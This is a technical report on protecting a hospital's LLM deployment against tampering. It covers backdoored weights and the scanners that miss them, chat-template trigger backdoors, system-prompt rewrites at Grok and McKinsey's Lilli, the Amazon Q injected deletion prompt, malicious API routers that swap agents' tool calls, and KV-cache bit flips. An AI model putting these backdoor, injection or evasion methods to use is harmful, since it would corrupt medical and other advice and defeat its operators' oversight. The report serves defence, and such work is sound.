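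The hospital must decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because anyone can create a key and sign an altered model, and a program that checks only for a valid signature will approve it. Signing also adds little protection if the account that uploads files can sign them too. If the signing key is kept elsewhere, a thief who steals the upload password can't sign an altered model as the publisher. But an intruder in a build system that signs everything it produces gets a valid signature automatically.

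Publishers do not yet sign models routinely. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper on open-weight models, advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which suggests that unsigned models are not rare. A Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), says that in November 2026 Microsoft was still working on cryptographic signatures for Foundry, its platform for AI models. Publishers also have several schemes to choose from. Zeng and colleagues mention C2PA, which was created to authenticate photographs and video and now covers models, and a project by the security foundation OWASP for listing a model's components.

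For an unsigned model, the hospital can fetch the same revision through two separate routes, compare the hashes and sign its own list of hashes. The comparison would expose a tampered mirror or proxy, but not a change at the publisher, because both copies would contain it.

A check on the day of download cannot detect later changes to the file, so the hospital should repeat it whenever a server loads the model. Fogel and colleagues built a program to do this. It checks the publisher's signature, recomputes every hash, and blocks the model from loading if a file is missing, extra or different. In their test, it accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the backdoored copy, identifying exactly the six blocks of weights they had altered.

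If one program verifies a weight file at load time and another then reopens it, an intruder could swap the file in between. The loading program can prevent this by hashing the same bytes it is about to copy to the GPU. Someone with administrator rights on the GPU server could also turn off the check or change the identity it accepts, so the hospital should keep those settings on a system that the server's administrators cannot edit.

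Finally, the hospital should make the file hard to change. The GPU servers only need to read the weights, so their storage account should not have write permission. A separate publishing account can add new versions only after a second person approves. A patient who takes over the web application, or an intruder who takes over the serving program, then cannot use the permissions they gain to overwrite the stored model. The storage should also block overwriting or deletion of old versions, so the hospital has a clean copy to restore.

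### What a signature does not show

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. Zeng and colleagues warn that signed files can still be unsafe. An employee could have planted a backdoor before the signing, or the publisher could have built on someone else's model without knowing it had been altered.

The publisher's name may reveal little about where the weights came from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that NVIDIA's public documentation lists Alibaba's Qwen as the source of the base weights for some Nemotron models. NVIDIA's signature on such a model would show that NVIDIA released it, but the hospital would still have to ask what NVIDIA had checked in the Qwen weights.

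A signature also does not cover the copy in GPU memory, which a bit flip or a malicious driver could alter after the weights load. Fogel and colleagues say their program cannot detect changes made after the check. Finding these changes requires checks on the running model.

### Why behavioural tests come second

Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning to confirm where a file came from before testing what the model does. Their paper, as quoted by Help Net Security, explains that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

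Testing can miss a backdoor because the attacker picks the trigger and the tester may never try it. BadEngram's trigger was a meaningless string of three letters, a hyphen and four digits. There are about 176 million strings of that form, and a tester would not know the form. According to The Hacker News, some backdoors also respond to partial or approximate versions of their trigger. This makes them somewhat easier to find. But a trigger can also be an ordinary date or error message, or a topic that the model recognises from many small cues. AISLE notes that a topic trigger has no string to search for.

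Ordinary performance tests don't help much either. With one attempt at each task, the edited Qwen3.6-27B solved four fewer terminal tasks out of 88 than the original, a difference chance alone could easily produce. On one of the two mathematics competitions, one edited version matched the original's average score exactly.

Testing is still useful once the hospital knows which model it has. A genuine model may give bad medical advice, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. The hospital should therefore test the quantized version it will run, even if it quantized the model itself.

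Scanning the weights for backdoors is a possible supplement. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on two signs of a backdoor. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and their attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, behaves unusually when the trigger is present. Lazarus would probably avoid showing much of either sign. Its simplest version inserts the backdoor without training, so the model has no examples to memorise, and its edits come after the model's last attention step, so they cannot change how the model attends to a given text.

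Zeng and colleagues therefore built a Lazarus detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights and needs no original for comparison. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. In a registry of 10,000 models with ten backdoored, those rates would mean catching about nine of the ten and wrongly flagging about 970 clean models. The researchers also asked two leading AI models to inspect the files directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones.

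All the edited files were variants of three base models and were made with the same method. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner would reliably detect edits by an attacker who designs around it.

Comparing the weights with the original is more dependable. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas normal retraining makes small changes to many weights, so the edit stands out even in a legitimately adapted model. An attacker's changes might be less obvious if they came from ordinary retraining, as ProjectDiscovery's apparently did. The hospital can make the comparison only if it has a trusted copy of the original.

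## Protecting stored system prompts

The hospital's model weights should change only during planned updates, so any other change is suspect. People edit the system prompt much more often. If a manufacturer recalls a drug, for example, a pharmacist may want to add a warning that same day. The hospital has to allow that edit but block one that deletes the rule about doses.

Many operators store the system prompt as a row in a database, which makes it easy to edit. The application fetches the row when someone asks a question, so an edit takes effect without the review, testing and installation that a software release normally involves. The database checks only whether the account making the edit has permission to write, so it can't distinguish an approved edit from one that an intruder made through the same account.

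A system prompt stored in a configuration file on the server has a similar weakness. The application reads the file at start-up or every few minutes, so anyone who can write to it can change the model's instructions without changing the application's version number. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo) extends the point to other settings that applications store this way, such as the rules for which documents the model sees. An attacker could alter those settings to change the model's answers without editing the prompt.

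### The flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an internal chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no password or inside knowledge, and within two hours it could read and write the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

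The agent started from technical documentation that McKinsey had left public. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where an application accepts requests, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database and had a SQL injection flaw. Applications use the language SQL to send commands to a database, and an injection flaw lets outside text become part of a command because the application doesn't keep the two separate. Lilli handled the search terms safely but not the names of the fields that contained them. The agent learned a little more about the command from the error messages at each of 15 attempts, until the database began returning live data.

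Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, without a new release. It does not claim to have changed any prompts, and no other account reports a change. The case is therefore evidence that a live system was vulnerable, but not that anyone tampered with its prompts.

Reports often put the number of exposed prompts at 95. The Stack quotes a security director at another company who mentioned 95 writable system prompts, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the database reportedly held that many. CodeWall itself reported 95 "configs" across 12 types of model, which include model settings as well as prompts. CodeWall lists these configs among the things its agent found beyond the database, so it is unclear how many prompts an attacker could have changed.

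CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. By CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm fixed the problem within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention prompts.

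Most of the details come from CodeWall, which ended its report by inviting potential customers to get in touch. It has not published the exact requests its agent sent, so, as D'Angelo notes, every step and record count cannot be confirmed from public information. CodeWall says 46.5 million chat messages were accessible. That would be compatible with McKinsey's finding if the agent counted the messages without reading client material, but neither company has said that this is what happened. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability, and Price says McKinsey staff read and amended CodeWall's post before publication.

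A database can record every write if its administrators turn that feature on, so CodeWall overstates its case when it says that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. However, an edit made through an injection flaw would appear under the application's own account, among its normal writes. Investigators would also need a copy of the old prompt to see what had changed.

Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers missed the flaw for more than two years. The hospital should therefore assume its application has a similar flaw and make sure that flaw would not give access to the prompt.

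An operator can also expose prompts without any flaw in the code. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no login by default and normally accepts requests only from the same machine. If an administrator opens it to the internet, a stranger can read the system prompts stored with its models. The same interface can save a model under an existing name with different instructions, so a stranger could probably change many of these prompts too. But some administrators put a proxy in front of the server that blocks requests to save models, so a scan that only reads prompts cannot show how many of them a stranger could change.

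### Unauthorized changes to Grok

The best-documented cases of confirmed tampering involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, but did not say how long it had been there.

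eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. Either nobody looked at it, or someone looked and let it pass. A mandatory approval step would fix only the first problem.

The May change was far more conspicuous. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites questions about a picture of a dog and about a baseball player's performance. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this went on for several hours.

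VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the person had circumvented its review process, but did not identify them or explain how they did it. The company promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an insider was responsible, as in February. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

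Outsiders could confirm Grok's behaviour but not the text that caused it. The version of the prompt that circulated came from Grok itself. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports that Zeynep Tufekci, who had shared it, warned that Grok might have made it up. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that the instruction had gone to a separate program that supplied Grok with an analysis of each post. If he was right, a check of Grok's main prompt would have missed the change. Grok also told users that a rogue employee was to blame, but this isn't independent evidence, because a model has no record of who edited its prompt.

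It was also hard to separate the effects of the tampering from those of xAI's approved instructions. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts. But Newsday found that the prompt xAI published that day also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

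In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that this appeared to stem from an update that included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that xAI then removed the instruction. xAI had made the change itself, so a check for unauthorized edits would not have caught it.

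The July episode also revealed a gap in xAI's publication of prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that the published history lacked a sentence xAI blamed for the posts, and criticised the company for updating that history by hand. Publication can still be useful, because when xAI next adjusted the prompt, Willison (2025) could link to the exact change and pick out the most relevant new line. However, readers still had to trust that the published prompt matched the one in use.

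An unchanged prompt also doesn't guarantee an unchanged model. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suggests further training as one possible explanation.

### Instructions inserted into Amazon Q

Moving a system prompt from an editable database row to the application's code prevents edits through the database, but an outsider may still be able to change the code. This happened to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had an access key with excessive permissions. An attacker used the key to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the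 release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

The added code ran when a user opened the extension. It was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, according to INCIBE's official vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). The commands were intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). A syntax error made the call fail, which AWS says prevented any changes to customers' systems. AWS withdrew the compromised version and released a clean one, 1.85.0.

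This attack failed, but it was a confirmed case of tampering with a released product. The reports describe an added instruction, not a change to the assistant's existing system prompt. But an attacker with the same key could have edited any prompt in that repository, and the automatic release would have sent the edited prompt to customers.

### Altered chat templates

An operator that protects its own prompt can still run a model with someone else's instructions, because the chat template, which formats messages for the model, can also add text. GGUF files store this template with the weights. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a Pillar Security report, Fogel (2025) warned that an attacker could hide instructions in the template.

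Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more widely in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Their altered template searches the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds the phrase, it puts the attacker's text at the start of the input, ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same input as the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds, and leaves the weights unchanged.

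At the hospital, the trigger could be an ordinary phrase such as "missed a dose". The stored prompt would still contain the rule against suggesting dose changes, and an administrator who inspected it would find nothing wrong. Only patients who used the phrase would get answers affected by the extra instructions.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. The trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and they measured no loss without it. In another test, the altered templates made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. The paper reports success rates above 80%, while Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports rates above 90%. The attack worked in four serving programs, including vLLM and Ollama.

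In 3,868 test runs from two public benchmarks, the altered templates also took control of agents' tools despite every defence the benchmarks offered. Those defences try to stop malicious text in a message or document from acting as an instruction. The template adds its text later, so a filter that checks only the incoming message misses it, though one that checks the finished input could catch it.

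These are laboratory results, and the attacker still has to persuade someone to download the altered file, though that may not be difficult. According to the paper, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files as of April 2026, many of them from volunteers who compress and republish other people's models. The researchers' altered files passed all the site's automated security scans.

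The one claim of altered templates in public files comes from *Canary*, an anonymous and undated report. It describes a scan of about 185,000 models that found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty of them tried to run code on the user's machine, and four changed the model's behaviour. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions, but that model's name begins with "test", so it may have been an experiment. The report does not show that any of these files harmed anyone.

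Templates are easier to check than compressed weights. Quantizing a model doesn't require changing its template, so the hospital can compare the template in a stranger's file line by line with the publisher's. Some differences will be harmless, because volunteers also fix mistakes in templates. Checking them is practical because the 180,000 repositories contain only 3,130 distinct templates.

### Controls on prompt changes

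The table gives the estimated effect each control would have had in these cases. The estimates for Lilli and the altered template assume that an attacker had exploited the weakness.

| Control | Lilli | Grok, February | Grok, May | Amazon Q | Altered template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep prompts as reviewed code | Stops it | Reviewers missed it | Someone bypassed review | Attacker could write to the repository | Helps if reviewers read the template |
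| Require a second approver | No effect | Stops it if the approver objects | Stops it if nobody can bypass the rule | Stops it if the rule covers automated accounts | Helps if the approver checks the template |
| Remove the application's write access | Stops it | No effect | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |
| Check a signature when loading | Stops it if the key is elsewhere | Stops it if the signer objects | Stops it if signing requires approval | No effect if the build system signs automatically | Stops it if the signature covers a verified template |
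| Log a hash with each request | Reveals it | Dates it | Dates it | Little use on customers' machines | Reveals it if the hash covers the template's output |
| Publish the prompt | No effect if only the approved text is public | Visible prompt exposed it | Exposes it if publication is automatic | Code was already public | File was already public |

If the hospital moves its prompt from the database to its code repository, where changes are reviewed, an attacker can no longer use a flaw like Lilli's to rewrite it. Edits become slower, so the hospital needs a quick release path for changes that affect only the prompt. Before each release, it can run a fixed set of test questions, including a patient's question about whether to double a dose. These tests might catch a harmful change that everyone had approved, like Grok's in July.

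The repository itself should require two people to approve any change to a system prompt, because the May change to Grok happened despite an existing review process. The rule has to cover administrators and automated accounts, since the attacker in the Amazon Q case used a build system's key. At the hospital, one of the two approvers should be a pharmacist or doctor, who is more likely than a programmer to recognise a dangerous change to the dose rule. Two people on call can approve urgent edits within minutes.

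If the hospital has to keep its prompt in a database, the easiest effective protection is to deny the public application write access to it. The application uses an account that can only read the prompt, and staff edit it through a separate tool with its own account. An injection flaw in the public application could still expose the prompt but could not change it. If the application also lets users write instructions for their own assistants, the hospital would have to store those separately from the rules that apply to everyone.

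After the second approval, the approval system signs the prompt. The application checks the signature each time it loads the prompt and refuses to use one that fails. As with model files, a hash stored beside the prompt would not be enough. The signature should also cover a version number, and the application should reject older versions so that an intruder can't bring back a genuine prompt from before the drug recall. The check cannot detect changes made after loading, on the way to the inference server.

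**Logging a hash of the prompt with each request** does not prevent tampering, but it shows which answers an altered prompt affected. xAI's statement about the May incident gave a start time but no end time, and a log of hashes would have given both. The hospital should keep the log where the application can add entries but not edit them. To catch an altered template, the inference server has to hash the finished input up to the start of the first user message. A triggered backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues built would then produce an unfamiliar hash for exactly the affected requests. If the prompt includes the date, the expected hash will change every day.

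**Publication.** Users exposed the February change to Grok because they could read its prompt, but few companies publish theirs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of eight AI companies, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts covered its own apps but not the service it sells to developers, and they left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The EU's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the report goes to regulators, not the public.

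Publishing a system prompt also helps only if someone reads it. Amazon Q's repository was public, and the malicious code still reached a release. The hospital could show its rules for the model to the staff who use it every day, so that a nurse who sees a draft letter suggesting a new dose would recognize that something is wrong and know whom to tell.

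## Protecting prompts and cached context on the network

A system prompt can pass its signature check when the application loads it and still change on the way to the model. Suppose the hospital puts an API gateway in front of its GPU servers. The gateway accepts requests in one format and forwards each to a suitable model, and the hospital uses it to send discharge letters to a hosted model when its own servers are busy. The hospital buys access to that model through a reseller to save money. Each program in the table can then read the system prompt.

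| Point on the path | Why it decrypts the request | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Company proxy | To scan traffic for malware and leaked data | Prompt, question and answer |
| API gateway or reseller | To choose a model, add the access key and count usage | The same, and which model answers |
| Load balancer | Often, to decide which server gets the request | Prompt, question and answer |
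| Inference server | To run the model on the text | All of these, and the KV cache |

TLS, the encryption used by https web addresses, protects the connection between two neighbouring programs. Someone with access only to the cable between them can't read the request or change it unnoticed. But the hospital's application opens its TLS connection to the gateway, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the next program. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore alter the text without breaking any encryption. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the customer's software has no way to check whether it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

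Resellers also buy from other resellers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a request passing through a marketplace seller, a wholesaler of access keys and a large routing service before it reaches the model's host. Each intermediary can read and rewrite the request, but the customer chose only the marketplace seller.

### What routers have altered

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 API routers, the gateways and resellers that pass requests to model providers. They bought access to 28 through online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed test environment and executed every tool call that came back. A tool call is a model's structured instruction to another program, such as a command to install a software package.

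The researchers confirmed that nine routers in live service, one paid and eight free, tampered with model responses by replacing a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. They also found theft, which does not require altering responses. Seventeen free routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Two of the nine routers concealed their malicious behavior. One did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running without human approval on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short trial therefore can't show that a router is safe. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and included no private company gateways, so the hospital can't use nine in 428 as an estimate of the risk at its own gateway.

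The study also does not show how often routers rewrite system prompts. It counted a router as malicious only if the router changed a tool call into an attacker's command or package, so one that only deleted a sentence from a system prompt would not have been counted.

A reseller can also replace the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. For the hospital, such a drop in accuracy could be as harmful as a swapped weight file, even if nobody touched a file. The identification test is probabilistic, and an unreliable service can also give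 worse answers, so the audit is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it in each case or show intent.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines in the laboratory what happens after a router alters a response. The researchers inserted each of 400 malicious tool calls into three software-repair tasks, giving 1,200 runs per setting. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, four widely used coding agents, blocked none of them. Some settings included automatic review, but the review requests went through the same router. The tests left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the result doesn't apply to a developer who reads every command. In further tests with Claude Code and four models, the injections reduced task success by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so someone who checked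 only whether the task succeeded would probably not notice them.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

Even an honest operator's gateway is dangerous if an attacker has altered its software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published altered versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build system.

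PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the LiteLLM package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the affected versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it warns everyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version during a period of more than five hours. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated builds may download a package many times.

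The attackers had added code to the gateway. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), this code collected passwords and cloud keys, sent them to the attackers, and installed a program that regularly fetched more code to run. These three accounts confirm tampering with the gateway, but none reports a changed prompt or answer. The attackers could also have altered the text passing through the gateway, because some of their code was in the file that runs it, and the gateway handles prompts in readable form.

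### Traffic between machines in the cluster

Weights and KV caches may also travel between GPU servers when an operator splits a large model across several machines, or uses some machines to process prompts and others to generate the answers. Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) for this, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving its operating system. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) gives speeds above 100 gigabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, the hospital's 140 GB of weights would take about 11 seconds to transfer.

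The same paper notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a network-card design for RDMA over Ethernet, adds that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its access controls. RDMA checks an access key for the memory region and a running packet number, but someone who can read unencrypted packets can read both. Each packet also carries a checksum to catch accidental errors, but the checksum involves no secret, so an attacker can change the data and recompute it.

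*NeVerMore* (2022) shows how to insert forged packets into other programs' RDMA connections over both Ethernet and InfiniBand, a specialised network common in AI clusters. The attacker needs an account on the same machine as the victim, but not administrator rights. The attack works partly because the packets identify the receiving connection but not the sending one. It also worked on connections protected by IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, so encrypting the link between two machines may not stop an attacker already on one of them.

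That experiment targeted storage traffic, which on some systems would include weight files. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated altering a language model's weights or KV cache in transit over RDMA. The weaknesses are well established, but using a forged packet to change a model's behaviour in a useful way remains untested.

### Tampering with the KV cache

The hospital's signatures and hashes cover the prompt as text and the weights as files. Once the server has processed the prompt, however, the model works from the cached keys and values instead of the text. For each new token, the model's attention mechanism combines them as follows:

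output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is a vector computed from the current token, kᵢ and vᵢ are the cached key and value of token i, and d is the length of each key. The key determines how much influence a token has, and the value determines what it contributes. Suppose a word in the hospital's dose rule has a score, q · k / √d, of 5. If an attacker sets its key to zero, the score drops to 0 and exp(score) falls from about 148 to 1. The word's influence relative to the other tokens falls by the same factor. The stored prompt and the weights still match their hashes.

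*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) studies changes of this kind by altering cached keys at chosen layers. It also tests lightweight defences, which only partly reduced the damage. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) replaced a stretch of the cache with one computed from text on another topic. Across 324 configurations on Qwen 3 models, the answer could change topic only when they replaced the stretch in every layer. Some changes were immediate and lasting, some were delayed, and in some cases the model partly returned to the original topic.

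This attack requires reading and writing the cache, which in practice means controlling the serving program. An attacker with that control could also edit the prompt in memory, but changing the cache leaves the prompt unchanged, so anyone who logged or inspected it would see the original text.

*CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that flips a single bit in a cached value to make the model give a wrong classification of the attacker's choice. The attacker finds suitable positions in advance on a public model with the same architecture, and the flip takes the place of a trigger phrase. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that the CacheTrap researchers confirmed the attack with a physical bit flip on an A6000, a workstation GPU. The flip affected the short-lived cache of one request. By contrast, Huang and colleagues, cited in the same paper, injected memory faults into the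 cache and found only modest drops in benchmark accuracy.

A bit flip in the shared cache of a system prompt affects more people. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that vLLM shares cached blocks between all customers by default. At the hospital, one altered block could affect every patient's conversation until the server discarded it.

An attacker may also make the server use the wrong cached numbers without changing the numbers themselves. vLLM keeps a table that records which cache blocks belong to each request. *BlockJack* (2026) describes a memory fault in such a table that makes a victim's request read cached text from the attacker's request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* also cites a software route that needs no memory fault, in which two different prompts produce the same cache fingerprint and one request receives the other's blocks. All of these are laboratory findings, and there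 appears to be no public report of anyone altering a KV cache in a live service.

### Controls and their costs

The hospital should begin by removing intermediaries. If it bought directly from the model's provider, it would lose the reseller's discount. Without the gateway, it would also lose automatic switching between models and a single place to manage access keys. If model traffic bypassed the company proxy, the security team could no longer see that traffic.

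For the connections that remain, the hospital can require the programs at each end to authenticate each other with certificates. An intruder on the hospital's network then can't pose as the gateway or send requests straight to the inference server. Staff have to issue and renew the certificates, and an expired one can stop the service. As Crosley explains, authentication identifies the router but doesn't show that it passed the text on unchanged.

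On its own GPU servers, the hospital can run a small service that adds the approved system prompt after a request has passed through the gateway, and rejects any request that already contains a system message. The gateway then never handles the dose rule, although it could still rewrite a patient's question or the answer. The hospital has to maintain one more service and send prompt updates to every GPU server.

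Signatures can also protect requests and answers. The application signs the whole request, including the time and a random number that prevents the request from being reused, and the inference server checks the signature before running the model. The server signs its answer in the same way. The keys must be handled carefully, and a gateway that converts requests to another format will break the signatures.

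With a hosted model, the hospital depends on the provider to sign each response. Liu and colleagues propose that providers do this, but according to Crosley they found no major provider that did. Crosley lists the fields the signature would cover as the model's name, the tool call, the reason the model stopped and a random number from the customer. The list does not include the prompt, so a router could alter the system prompt, obtain a genuine answer to the altered version and return it with a valid signature. The provider could close this gap by also signing a hash of the request it received.

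Xie and colleagues built a router, Aegis, that needs no help from the provider. It handles readable text only inside a hardware-isolated part of the processor, and the customer's software checks an attestation before sending anything. Aegis blocked all four kinds of router attack they tested and added about six milliseconds per request. Its security depends on the hardware and the provider being trustworthy, and the router's operator has to adopt it.

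Filters on the customer's side are easier to install but less reliable. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a filter that allowed only approved websites and packages blocked every ordinary injected command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, but attacks designed to evade it always succeeded. A similar filter tested by Fu and colleagues stopped only 31% to 44% of their injections, many of which involved no website or package. A second model that reviewed each action stopped 39% to 64% of the injections, but 9% to 53% of the actions it blocked were harmless. These filters protect agents that run commands, but they wouldn't detect a changed dose in a discharge letter.

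If the hospital keeps LiteLLM, it should install an exact version and check its hash. LiteLLM says customers who used its official container image, which fixed its package versions, were unaffected in March. PyPI also suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases, so that others have time to find malware. But waiting also delays security fixes, which arrive as new releases too. Crosley describes a later LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of their choice. The hospital would need a way to install a fix for such a flaw immediately.

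Within the cluster, the hospital can encrypt RDMA traffic, preferably in the network hardware to reduce the load on the main processors. The encryption must authenticate each packet, because some forms of encryption hide data without revealing changes to it. Older network cards may need replacing. Since *NeVerMore*'s attack starts on the victim's own machine, the hospital should also keep other customers' programs off servers that use these links.

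Separate caches limit how many people one altered block can affect. vLLM can add a value called a salt to the cache fingerprint so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that this setting is optional and separates groups or organisations, not individual users. Salting also does not prevent bit flips.

Keeping a separate copy of the cached prompt for each clinic takes extra memory and computation. If the hospital's model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made of 128 BF16 numbers, then every cached token takes about 0.33 MB. A 2,000-token system prompt takes about 0.66 GB. Separate copies for 20 clinics would use about 13 GB, and the server would process the same prompt 20 times.

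## Closing the route through management controllers and network cards

An intruder who can't log in to the hospital's GPU servers may still be able to reach two smaller computers inside each server: the baseboard management controller (BMC) used for remote management and the data processing unit (DPU) that connects the server to the network. The BMC can restart the server and change how it boots, and the DPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory. Security software in the server's operating system may not detect an intruder on either device. Because the hospital rents its servers, the cloud company owns both devices, and the hospital may not know who made them.

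*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker who already has administrator rights there doesn't need the management controller or the network card. These components are more useful to an attacker who can't get those rights, or who wants to keep control of a server after its owner reinstalls everything.

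### From the management network to the model

The attack has four steps, and a different protection should stop each one.

1. The attacker gets onto the management network, which connects the BMCs and often the DPUs, perhaps with an administrator's stolen login. Isolating that network should prevent this.
2. They take over a controller through a firmware flaw or a weak password. Firmware updates and strong passwords should prevent this, and signature checks should keep them from installing firmware of their own.
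3. They move from the controller to the server. From a BMC, they can change how the server starts. Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only software with an approved signature, should limit what they can run. From a DPU, they can use DMA, which the IOMMU should restrict.
4. They change the weights, the prompt or the code of a program that handles them. Checks at loading should catch changes made before that point, but not later ones.

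With DMA, the attacker can change the weights while they pass through host memory on their way to the GPU. If the loading program has already hashed those bytes, its check won't detect the change. Once the weights are in GPU memory, changing the host's copy no longer affects the model's answers, so the attacker needs access to GPU memory. The DPU may have that access in clusters where network cards exchange data directly with GPUs.

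A system prompt in host memory is short and readable, but the application may create a new copy for every request, so the attacker would have to keep finding and editing new copies. Changing the code of the serving program is more practical. The altered program could add a sentence to every prompt or overwrite weights in GPU memory, which it already has permission to modify. An attacker who still controls the DPU can repeat the change after a restart.

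### Eclypsium's demonstration

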